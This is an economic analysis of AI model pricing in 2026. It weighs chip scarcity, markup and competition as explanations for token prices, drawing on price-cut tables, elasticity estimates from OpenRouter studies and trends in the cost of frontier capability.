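Off-peak capacity still has value to the seller, who can use it for research. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours. If training could fill every quiet hour and were worth as much as serving customers, sellers would have little reason to offer a batch discount. The 50% discount suggests that capacity is worth more to the seller during busy hours, or that markup is a large part of the standard price.

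Fast replies also cost more to serve, up to about three times as much in Erdil's model, so cost could explain a price of twice the standard rate even without a shortage. Anthropic's earlier fast mode for Opus, at six times the standard price, is harder to explain by cost alone. *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), describes it as a higher-margin product that businesses were happy to pay for.

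### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When sales grow at a steady rate, the computing power in use soon grows at about the same rate, here about 1.6-fold every six months.

Demand for tokens is harder to measure. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that the hosting company Fireworks processes 25 trillion tokens a day, about nine times as many as OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. It also reports that OpenRouter handles 5% to 10% of the world's tokens. Together these figures would give Fireworks between 45% and 90% of all tokens, which is hard to believe given the size of OpenAI and Google, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

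Revenue is a better guide. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $10.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $27 billion in the third, a 2.6-fold rise in six months. Growth in the number of chips couldn't have matched that alone, but each chip also does more work as models and software improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the same chips do about 1.7 times as much after six months. Combined with 1.6 times as many chips, that gives 2.7 times the output, close to the growth in revenue. But prices were falling, so the amount of work customers bought grew faster than revenue. On these rough figures, demand was still growing faster than supply in mid-2026, unless the two companies obtained a growing share of the world's chips.

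Only some new capacity goes to customers. In a financial estimate for 2026, 22V Research (2026) assumes that Anthropic sells about half of its compute and that its chips are in use 60% of the time. Anthropic hasn't confirmed either number. In the first quarter, OpenAI spent about two and a half times as much on research and development as on serving customers, though the research and development figure includes salaries.

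Research may take a growing share of compute. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train a frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as the computing power of new chips. If both trends continued, the share of the world's AI compute needed for one frontier training run would roughly double each year. But in the example above, if the research team wanted 600 chips instead of 300, the seller could add 300 chips and the price would still be $12.

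More supply is on its way. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. That is 43% more chips, so the average chip would have to be 75% more powerful to keep computing power growing 2.5-fold. According to InterCapital, Anthropic signed two contracts in April, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

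SemiAnalysis reported in October that 60 gigawatts of data centers were under construction, with 50 gigawatts due to open in 2027, and warned that the shortage could then move from buildings to chips. A new US rule may help American buyers sooner by limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers. SemiAnalysis expects some of those chips to go to the United States instead.

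Computing capacity responds slowly to demand. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so one ordered during the crunch of spring 2026 won't open until 2028. Bank of America, which Tunguz cites, expects demand to exceed supply through 2029.

### Temporary crunch or lasting scarcity

Nishball and colleagues argued in May that scarcity had given frontier companies lasting power over prices. They estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models had risen from 38% to more than 70% within the year. Based on the second-quarter accounts, a 70% margin would mean that at most 62% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers, which is plausible.

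They gave two reasons why competition wouldn't reduce this margin. One is that a seller whose chips are already full has little reason to cut prices, because it couldn't serve the customers it would take from rivals. Each frontier company can therefore charge what its tokens are worth to the buyer. To support this, they forecast that demand for TSMC's most advanced chip production would exceed capacity in the second half of 2026, and noted that memory factories were already running above 90% of capacity.

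The other reason for high prices is that buyers don't regard open-weight models as good substitutes. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model priced at $0.95 for input and $4 for output, put very little pressure on the price of Claude Opus. The lack of good substitutes would allow a high price even if chips were plentiful, so it supports markup rather than scarcity as the explanation.

In July, the independent technology analyst Evans called the situation "transitory" in *Ways to think about token pricing*. Evans expects a trillion dollars or more of investment in data centers to add supply while models and software become more efficient, but doesn't predict when supply will catch up. The surge in demand in early 2026 came almost entirely from software development, a fairly small field, so a popular new use could bring the shortage back.

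Evans' main comparison is with mobile data. Fifteen years ago, smartphone traffic overwhelmed the networks and operators rushed to add capacity. Traffic has since grown by several orders of magnitude and the industry takes in about a trillion dollars a year, but the operators' share prices have stayed flat because companies that built on top of the networks captured the value. Evans prefers this comparison to one with the overbuilding of fiber-optic cable around 2000, because most of the cost of fiber was digging the trenches and adding traffic later was cheap, whereas serving more tokens always takes more chips.

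Evans also gives a counterexample from chipmaking, where the cost of a leading factory doubled about every four years until only TSMC was left at the frontier. The same could happen in frontier AI if training becomes too expensive for all but one or two companies. For now, though, several companies make similar models from mostly the same science and data, and Evans thinks something would have to change for any of them to keep high margins once the compute shortage ends.

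The two analyses agree that chips were scarce in 2026, but differ on how long demand can exceed supply and on whether rivals' models are close enough substitutes to force prices down afterward. SemiAnalysis was right that chip rents would keep rising, at least until the autumn. But Nishball and colleagues also wrote that agents had "permanently increased the market-clearing price per token", and within six months Anthropic and OpenAI had both cut the prices of their leading models. By late November, according to Parekh, SemiAnalysis was reporting the first signs that chip prices were cooling.

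Suppliers may also take more of the scarcity rent, as they already do on Anthropic's short-term capacity. Nishball and colleagues calculated that the owner of Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, would need to charge about $4.92 per chip-hour to earn a normal return. At the going rate for computing power, customers could pay up to $12.25. If Nvidia or the data centers raised their prices toward that limit, AI companies' margins would shrink, but token prices wouldn't have to rise, because the chip time would be worth the same to the next user.

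### Price cuts during the shortage

Parekh reports that between late August and late November the rent for a B200 rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. If scarcity set token prices, they should have risen along with chip rents. For both changes to fit the formula above, the chip time per token would have had to fall by about two thirds in three months (0.51 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 0.34). At the pace that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for algorithmic progress, a fall that large would take almost a year.

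But efficiency can improve faster than that. Nishball and colleagues report that, on the same Nvidia hardware, the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 produced about 1,000 tokens per second per chip with basic software and 14,000 with the best software. The best setup of the newer GB300 system produced 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 setup, or 32 times as many with numbers stored in 4 bits. The newer chip costs about 70% more to own and run, so the cost per token falls by a factor of 10 to 19.

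They also think Anthropic's margin on Opus rose after the company cut its price by two thirds in November 2025. A seller whose chips are all in use has reason to pass efficiency gains on to customers even without competitors. If the same chips can suddenly generate twice as many tokens, the seller has to lower the price to sell them all.

This explanation works less well for uneven price cuts. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% but left the standard price of GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged. Unless Luna had become five times as efficient, an hour of chip time on Luna earned less than before, while an hour on Sol earned at least as much as before. If the chips were interchangeable and customers were waiting, OpenAI should have moved chips from Luna to Sol.

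Perhaps the chips weren't interchangeable. A small model can run on older or loosely connected chips that are of little use for a frontier model. Constantin (2026) describes a similar problem in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceX rented the site out after connection delays and mismatched chips made it hard to link to its other data centers. But Anthropic was willing to pay $1.25 billion a month for it, so capacity that one company can't use may still be valuable to another. Rents for the old H100 also rose 22% in the weeks after the Luna cut. If OpenAI had spare chips of that kind, it was giving up rising rental income by using them for cheap tokens.

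New contracts are a better explanation for Anthropic. Capacity arrives in large blocks, and a company that has just received one may have more than it can sell at the old price. Anthropic's compute spending rose 77% between the second and third quarters, though part of that was the higher cost of short-term capacity. More capacity was due in December. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted chips are in place. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

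The timing still doesn't fit the explanation that prices fell because new capacity had arrived. The B200's rental price peaked on November 8. Anthropic had already made two large price cuts by then, and it lowered the input and output prices of its top models on November 9. It may have cut early to win customers for the capacity it was expecting, but a company only needs to do that if those customers can buy from someone else.

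## Weak competition as a reason for high prices

A company without close rivals can keep its prices high even when chips are plentiful. Frontier AI companies were roughly in that position until 2026, because there were few of them and most buyers didn't choose the cheaper alternatives. Competition then grew, and the year's price cuts are more consistent with stronger competition than with the chip shortage. From June to November, prices per token fell by about 90% for the smallest models, which many companies sell, but by only 20% for the most capable ones.

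### From few sellers to high prices

The argument has four steps:

1. Only a few companies sell frontier models.
2. Their customers see other models as poor substitutes.
3. Each company can therefore charge more than its serving cost without losing many customers.
4. When a close substitute arrives, prices fall, even if nobody has added any chips.

The scarcity argument, by contrast, predicts that prices fall when capacity grows.

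How far a seller can go depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity *e* is constant and above 1, the most profitable price is

price = serving cost × *e* ÷ (*e* − 1)

With a serving cost of $10, the formula gives a price of $20 at an elasticity of 2, $12.50 at 5 and $11 at 11. A new rival raises the elasticity because customers can switch to it. The formula assumes that the seller has enough chips to serve everyone who wants to buy at that price. If it doesn't, the price is higher, and the difference is scarcity rent.

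### Better models, coordination and equal prices

A company can earn a markup simply by having a better model. In the earlier example with $5 of checking per attempt, a low-cost model that succeeded half the time cost $10.30 per completed task. A customer would therefore pay up to $4.27 per attempt for a frontier model that succeeds 90% of the time (0.9 × $10.30 − $5). If the low-cost model's success rate rose to 80%, its cost per completed task would fall to $6.44. The most a customer would pay for the frontier model would then fall to $0.79 per attempt, even though the frontier model's serving cost and the supply of chips would not have changed.

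Sellers can also keep prices high by agreeing, openly or tacitly, not to undercut each other, so customers pay more and get nothing extra. Equal prices can look like a sign of such an agreement. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart in September, and both cost $10 for input and $50 for output.

But companies that compete hard on similar products also tend to charge the same price, because the more expensive one loses customers. A newcomer may also copy a published price, and Anthropic had been charging $10 and $50 for Fable 5 since June. We can't tell from equal prices alone which explanation is right.

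The companies' later price cuts are better evidence on whether they coordinated. Coordination only works while nobody undercuts, and by November 17 both companies had lowered their top prices to $8 and $40. Also, although the list prices were equal, Astra cost 57% less per task than Fable 5.1 in Artificial Analysis's September tests.

Prices also match among the smallest models. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on short prompts (Willison, 2026). Haiku's predecessor cost ten times as much, so the sellers matched each other by lowering prices. These prices can be explained without an agreement between the sellers. Customers still have a reason to compare the models, because at xhigh reasoning effort they cost $0.10, $0.25 and $0.12 per task, respectively.

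### What buyers chose on OpenRouter

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, is the most detailed study of competition between models. It uses prices and token counts for more than 650 models from the routing service OpenRouter, records of companies' usage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Artificial Analysis's index of model capability. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, so market shares there may differ from those elsewhere.

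To compare prices at equal capability, they fitted this equation to 152 models:

ln(input price) = *α* + *β* × score + *γ* × open-weight + other features

"Open-weight" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one. The estimate of *γ* is −2.00, so an open-weight model costs *e*^−2 ≈ 0.13 times as much as a closed model with the same score, or 87% less. Other versions of the equation give 85% to 91%, and the 95% interval around the main estimate runs from about 67% to 94%. The main estimate comes from comparing open and closed models from the same developer, so the developer's reputation is unlikely to explain the gap. A later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, puts the discount at about 90%.

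Competition between hosts is the obvious reason for the discount on open-weight models. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models each had at least ten hosts, while most closed models had a single seller. Weighted by usage, open-weight models changed price in 10.5% of weeks and closed models in 0.9%. Closed models usually kept their launch price for as long as they were sold.

Most buyers still chose closed models. The paper's introduction puts the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30%, but its detailed results show the share rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model. Some of the price competition therefore came from closed models.

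The ten most used models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of all tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. When the leaders change this often, a company can charge extra for being ahead only for a short time.

Fewer companies compete within a single kind of work. Economists measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal companies. It was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, equivalent to two or three equal companies, and close to 8,000 for translation. But translation customers paid an average of only $0.17 per million input tokens, while customers working on search engine optimization paid $1.40. Evidently, having few sellers isn't enough to make prices high. Translation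 doesn't need a very capable model, so a dominant seller that raised its price would soon lose customers to many other sellers.

Companies also tend to stay with one model. On Azure, more than half used only one in a typical month. The share using several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of the companies using several still put over 90% of their usage on a single model. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so these figures provide little evidence about switching between developers.

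New releases give better evidence on switching. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival models barely changed. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same release, concludes that customers have lasting preferences for particular models. Such preferences let a company charge a markup even when its model isn't the most capable.

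### What the elasticity estimate can show

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how buyers respond to price. They used only open-weight models, because several hosts sell the same model at different prices. When one host's price fell by 1% relative to the others, it processed about 1.11% more tokens, with a 95% interval of 0.68% to 1.54%. Part of this response comes from OpenRouter's software, which sends more requests to cheaper hosts when customers let it choose the host.

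An elasticity of 1.11 is a poor guide to markups. The formula above would put the hosts' prices at ten times their serving costs, whereas Erdil estimated that prices for Llama 3 were less than twice serving costs. This is probably because the researchers measured day-to-day responses, while customers may take months to change hosts. A host that accounts for these slower responses will charge less than the formula suggests. The elasticity estimate also doesn't cover competition between closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

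### Cheaper models that buyers passed over

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to put a dollar value on buyers' preference for closed models. On OpenRouter, closed models had 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue, at an average of six times the price of open-weight models. Closed models led by only about 10% on benchmarks, and open-weight models typically caught up within three to six months.

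Nagle and Yue then calculated how much customers would have saved by switching whenever a closed model cost more and scored lower than an available open-weight model. They would have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of all customer spending through OpenRouter. When Nagle and Yue scale this up to a market of $35.1 billion, their preferred estimate of the savings is $24.8 billion.

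The scaling is uncertain because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. The calculation also considers only price and benchmark scores, so Nagle and Yue interpret the total as the value customers place on everything else rather than as wasted money.

The preference for closed models weakened in 2026, at least on OpenRouter. By June, according to Tunguz, open-weight models had 69% of the tokens that could be classified. If closed models still cost six times as much, they would have kept about 73% of spending (31 × 6 ÷ (31 × 6 + 69)). Tunguz also quotes Lindy, an AI assistant company that moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4 and expected to save millions of dollars. The shift to open-weight models came just before the large price cuts, as the competition argument would predict.

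### Other reasons for the price gap

Closed models may cost more to run than open-weight models with the same score. An 87% discount means that the closed model's price is about 7.4 times the open-weight model's. If serving costs were equal, closed models would sell for at least seven times their serving cost, unless the open-weight hosts were losing money. OpenAI's revenue in early 2026 was only about 1.6 times its serving cost. Cheap subscriptions lower that ratio, but they probably don't account for the whole difference.

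Reliability is another real advantage and a reason to pay more, since failures raise the cost of a completed task. A benchmark average doesn't fully reflect this advantage, because it doesn't show whether a model's failures are easy to notice.

Tests also don't measure some kinds of quality. Fradkin gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost $3 per million input tokens and, without its thinking mode, scored 60.4% on a programming test. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet Claude remained the most popular model in two leading coding programs. Programmers may have liked its style of work, or the programs may have suited it better.

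Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a company whose security or legal rules exclude Chinese models may be left with only a few sellers. If the rules only forbid sending data to China, the company can still run these models itself or use an American host.

The last reason is the effort of switching, which includes testing a new model and rewriting instructions that suited the old one. This effort is small on OpenRouter, where most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within a month (Tunguz, 2025). A large company with its own approval process probably switches much more slowly, which lets its supplier charge more without offering a better model.

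### The price cuts of June to December 2026

YipitData, a market research company, found that the average price businesses paid per token fell by only 6% from January to the end of May. The first cuts were to subscriptions. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reported in June that Google had lowered its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month and that OpenAI was considering cuts of its own.

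The next table shows the API prices over time, in dollars per million input and output tokens. Woolf gives most of the dates up to September, and Willison most of the later ones.

| Date | Model | Price | Change | Recent move by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | Same as GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 (June) |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | New small model | DeepSeek V4 Flash (April) |
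| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | Introductory price, permanent from August 10 | GPT-5.6 (June 26) |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | New model | GPT-5.6 on sale (July 9) |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | −80% | Opus 5 (July 24) |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | −20% | Opus 5 (July 24) |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | −20% / −33% | Sonnet 5 price made permanent (August 10) |
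| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | Cache reads −75% | Sol cut (August 21) |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | New top model | Fable 5.1 (September 1) |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | −20% | Grok 4.7 (September 21) |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | −50% | Opus 5.5 (same day) |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | −50% / −58% | Opus 5.5 (same day) |
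| By October 23 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | −90% | GPT-6 Luna (September 22) |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | −50% / −58% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 23) |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | −20% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 23) |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | −20% | Fable 5.2 (November 9) |
| December 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $4 / $20 | +100% | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 17) |

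Price changes are relative to the previous price of the same model or, for a new model, its predecessor's last price. The August cut to Sol was a promotion lasting until at least November 21, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI replaced Sol with a much cheaper model long before that date.

Woolf thinks the two companies were reacting to each other, tit for tat. The shortest gap was on September 22, when OpenAI released its new models about an hour after Opus 5.5. That is too little time to train a model, but a company can change a price in minutes. xAI had promoted Grok 4.7 on its low price the day before. According to Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, the new releases wiped out much of that price advantage within 24 hours.

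Kimi K3.1 Pro added competition near the top of the market. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot, charged $2 and $10 and promised to publish the parameters by November 4. Willison reports that Artificial Analysis scored it 55, below only Opus 5.5 at 58 and above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the frontier. Anthropic lowered the price of its top model 17 days later, although the timing doesn't prove that Kimi was the reason.

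Google, by contrast, raised prices on December 1, when its introductory prices ended. The output price of its flagship models had already risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations, according to Tunguz.

### Larger cuts where rivals are plentiful

The size of the cuts varied by type of model. Terra's launch price in the next table comes from *Better call Sol the workhorse*, a review of the GPT-5.6 models.

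| Model line | Earlier price | Price in late November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 (June) | $0.10 / $0.50 | 90–92% |
| Anthropic Haiku | $1 / $5 (August) | $0.10 / $0.50 | 90% |
| OpenAI Terra | $2.50 / $15 (July) | $1 / $5 | 60–67% |
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 (June) | $2 / $10 | 60–67% |
| Anthropic Opus | $5 / $25 (July) | $4 / $20 | 20% |
| Anthropic Fable | $10 / $50 (June) | $8 / $40 | 20% |
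| OpenAI Astra | $10 / $50 (September) | $8 / $40 | 20% |

Prices fell most where buyers had the most alternatives. If chips were interchangeable, an easing shortage would have lowered all prices by about the same percentage. DeepSeek V4 Flash had cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output since April. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 7 times as much for input and 21 times as much for output at launch, and 1.4 and 4.3 times as much after the July cut. Luna's successor costs less for input than DeepSeek V4 Flash did in April. Woolf notes that at its launch price, Luna would also have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

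Another possible explanation for the pattern is that small models have become more efficient faster than large ones, and that a new model with an old name may be much smaller than its predecessor. That can't explain the July cut to Luna's price, though, because the model hadn't changed.

Sol and Opus started at the same input price, but Anthropic later charged twice as much for Opus as OpenAI did for Sol. Anthropic may have been able to keep the higher price because Opus 5.5 scored highest in Willison's comparison.

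### How usage responded

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* shows what happened when prices fell. From July 27 to August 14, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter. OpenAI also cut the prices of both models on July 30, which brought the total discount to 60% on Terra and 90% on Luna. Sol stayed at its list price, so it provides a comparison. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the total discounts applied throughout and that the mix of input and output didn't change.

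| Model | Price compared with launch | Daily tokens | Spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | – |

The elasticity is the logarithm of the change in tokens divided by the logarithm of the change in price, ignoring the minus sign. For Luna, that is ln(13.8) ÷ ln(10) ≈ 1.1. Publicity about the discounts may also have raised usage, so the true response to price could be weaker.

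About three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models, and the rest came from other OpenAI models. OpenAI's total share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%. Many buyers of cheaper models therefore see rival products as substitutes, even if buyers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 did not.

Some of the new customers stayed after the promotion ended. Of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the promotion, 32% used them again in the following six days, and total usage was higher than before. They were still paying less than the launch price, because OpenAI's own price cuts remained in force. Sol's usage jumped as soon as its 50% discount began on August 17.

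These figures are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of chips for small models. OpenAI had to process almost 14 times as many Luna tokens for about 40% more revenue. A company with paying customers waiting for every chip would have little reason to accept that. But Luna and Terra together accounted for only 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens before the promotion, so the extra tokens may have needed few chips.

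Usage also grew across the market. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which, like OpenRouter, routes requests to many models. The average cost of a token there fell to 43% of its April level by October while total spending rose, so token use must have more than doubled (1 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 2.3). Mills reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, also found that total AI spending was rising as prices fell.

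This is known as the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Demirer and colleagues doubted that it would apply to AI in the short run. They estimated an elasticity barely above 1 for a single host, and much of the demand a host gains by cutting its price comes from other hosts, so total demand must respond less to lower prices. They expected a larger response over several years. Spending grew sooner than that, in 2026, but lower prices were only part of the reason, because better models also attracted customers.

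### Efficiency or competition

OpenAI and Anthropic attribute their price cuts to efficiency. Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited "improvements in caching and inference" for its September prices and that Anthropic said it was passing its savings on to customers. Woolf quotes Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 takes less compute to serve than Opus 5.

In the markup formula, price is a fixed multiple of serving cost, so even a monopoly would cut its price by 20% if its serving cost fell by 20%. The lower price would bring in enough new customers to make the cut worthwhile. Passing on a saving is therefore not evidence of strong competition, and the 20% cuts to Opus and Fable could have happened without any new rival.

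Luna's 80% price cut is too large for OpenAI to have been simply passing on savings. The savings it published at the time come to about 30% at most. If the new price covers the reduced cost, the launch price must have been at least 3.5 times the original serving cost (0.7 ÷ 0.2). If it doesn't, OpenAI is selling Luna at a loss. A company facing competition could have good reasons to cut a high margin or to sell at a loss. The published savings came from work on running GPT-5.6 Sol, so Luna's may have been larger, but Luna had been on sale for only three weeks when its price was cut.

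Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was making it harder for them to profit from AI. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Woolf adds that programmers can now switch models by changing a single setting, so sellers have little means of keeping them as customers.

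Rolfes saw the summer's cuts as segmentation instead, with companies selling cheap models to price-conscious customers and keeping prices high on their best ones. On this view, Meta sells its models near or below cost because it earns its money from advertising. The later cuts partly support Rolfes, since prices fell least for the top models. But Sol was a premium model in July, and by September its successor's input price was 60% lower.

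### Scarcity and markup against the same facts

The table sets both explanations against the main observations from 2026.

| Observation | Favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting lists for chips and limits on usage | Scarcity | Sellers with spare capacity wouldn't turn paying customers away |
| Extra payments for short-term capacity | Scarcity | AI companies expected to earn more from the chips than they cost |
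| Open-weight models about 87% cheaper at equal scores | Markup | Hosts need the same scarce chips |
| Luna's 80% cut three weeks after it went on sale | Markup | Published savings explain only about 30% |
| Small models' prices fell most | Markup | A change in scarcity should affect all models about equally |
| Token prices fell while chip rents rose | Markup | Scarcity should have pushed both up |
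| Half-price batches and double-price fast mode | Both | Chips are worth more at busy times, and patient customers are more sensitive to price |
| 20% cuts to Opus and Fable | Both | Lower serving costs could explain them |
| Equal prices for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Both | Similar models use similar chip time and compete for the same customers |
| Google's increase on December 1 | Both | It could reflect busy chips or customers who are unlikely to leave |

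Some of the evidence for markup has other possible explanations. The price gap between open-weight and closed models could partly reflect higher serving costs, and faster efficiency gains could have let token prices fall while chip rents rose. The July price cut to Luna is the hardest to explain without competition, because the price fell a lot in a short time while the model stayed the same.

The two causes can also reinforce each other, since sellers whose chips are fully used have little reason to compete on price. This may be why prices barely moved in the first five months of the year, even though several companies already sold strong models. OpenAI made the first large API price cuts. In April, it had announced higher usage limits while Anthropic was tightening its own.

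The evidence doesn't settle whether weak competition keeps prices high for the most capable models. Their prices fell by no more than efficiency gains could explain, so a large markup, a large scarcity rent or a high serving cost could remain. The end of the chip shortage would provide a better test. If chip rents fall sharply and frontier prices follow without a new rival, scarcity was keeping those prices high. If frontier prices instead don't fall until a close substitute arrives, the cause was markup.

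## The cost of the best available capability over time

By Roodman's estimate, the price of a fixed capability falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of reaching a record score, by contrast, rose 3- to 18-fold a year until late 2025. That rise seems to have stopped in 2026, when some new frontier models did better than their predecessors for less money. In the cases below, a much cheaper model matched the frontier model within one to twelve months.

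### Why one cost can rise while the other falls

Suppose the cost of reaching any given test score falls fivefold each year, while developers keep releasing models that score higher but need more computing.

| Score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| 70% | Not available | $3.00 | $0.60 |
| 85% | Not available | Not available | $9.00 |

A customer who needs only a score of 50% pays 96% less by the third year. Every score gets cheaper once a model has reached it, but a customer who always wants the best score pays $1 in the first year, $3 in the second and $9 in the third. In a more extreme example from Gundlach and colleagues, computing becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it, so the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

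Some work is beyond AI models at any price. In November 2026, Epoch AI's researchers tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on the institute's own work, and none met its standard for employees, according to *Our latest work*, its list of publications.

### How much progress came from higher spending

To find out how much of the rise in scores went with higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues fitted this equation with and without the cost term:

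logit(score) = *α* + *β* × years + *γ* × log(cost)

Without the cost term, *β* is the total yearly gain, and adding the term makes it the yearly gain at constant cost. The table shows both values for the best-value models and for the few models that set a new record.

| Test | Models | Data points | Yearly gain | At constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Best-value | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
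| GPQA Diamond | Record-setting | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best-value | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record-setting | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| AIME | Best-value | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| AIME | Record-setting | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

On GPQA Diamond, about half of the best-value models' progress was associated with higher spending. A yearly gain of 1.30 in log-odds raises a score from 50% to 79%, while a gain of 0.68 raises it only to 66%. Spending mattered much less on the other two tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that programming and mathematics benefited more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of each answer.

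The estimate of *γ* for best-value models on GPQA Diamond is 0.57. If the logarithm is base 10, which fits the study's other results, spending ten times as much raises the score about as much as ten months of progress at constant cost (0.57 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.84 years). The coefficients also imply that costs in this sample rose about 12-fold a year, since (1.30 − 0.68) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.09 and 10^1.09 ≈ 12.

The record-setting models don't show the same effect. Adjusting for cost leaves their yearly gain on GPQA Diamond unchanged and makes it larger on AIME, as if spending more had lowered scores. The samples, seven models on GPQA Diamond and five on AIME, are too small to be conclusive. Each record is also higher than the last by definition, so the date alone explains 97% of the variation on GPQA Diamond and leaves little for cost to explain. The claim that half of progress was associated with higher spending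 therefore holds for the best-value models on one test, but it isn't established for the frontier.

The estimate that the cost of setting a record rises 3- to 18-fold a year probably depends on the same handful of models, and its data end in November 2025.

### Top list prices from 2020 to December 2026

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collects 62 list prices from 2020 to early 2026 and fits a separate trend to each of three price tiers.

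| Tier, by input price | Time for price to halve | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Economy, under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Middle, $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship, over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Prices fell steadily in the cheap and middle tiers, though with a lot of scatter, while the flagship tier shows no clear trend. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which sold for an average of 31.5 times as much per token as other models. The ratio ranged from 83 times in late 2024 to about half in early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 arrived at $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Because DeepSeek could sell a reasoning model at that price, Du concludes that the premium came from market power.

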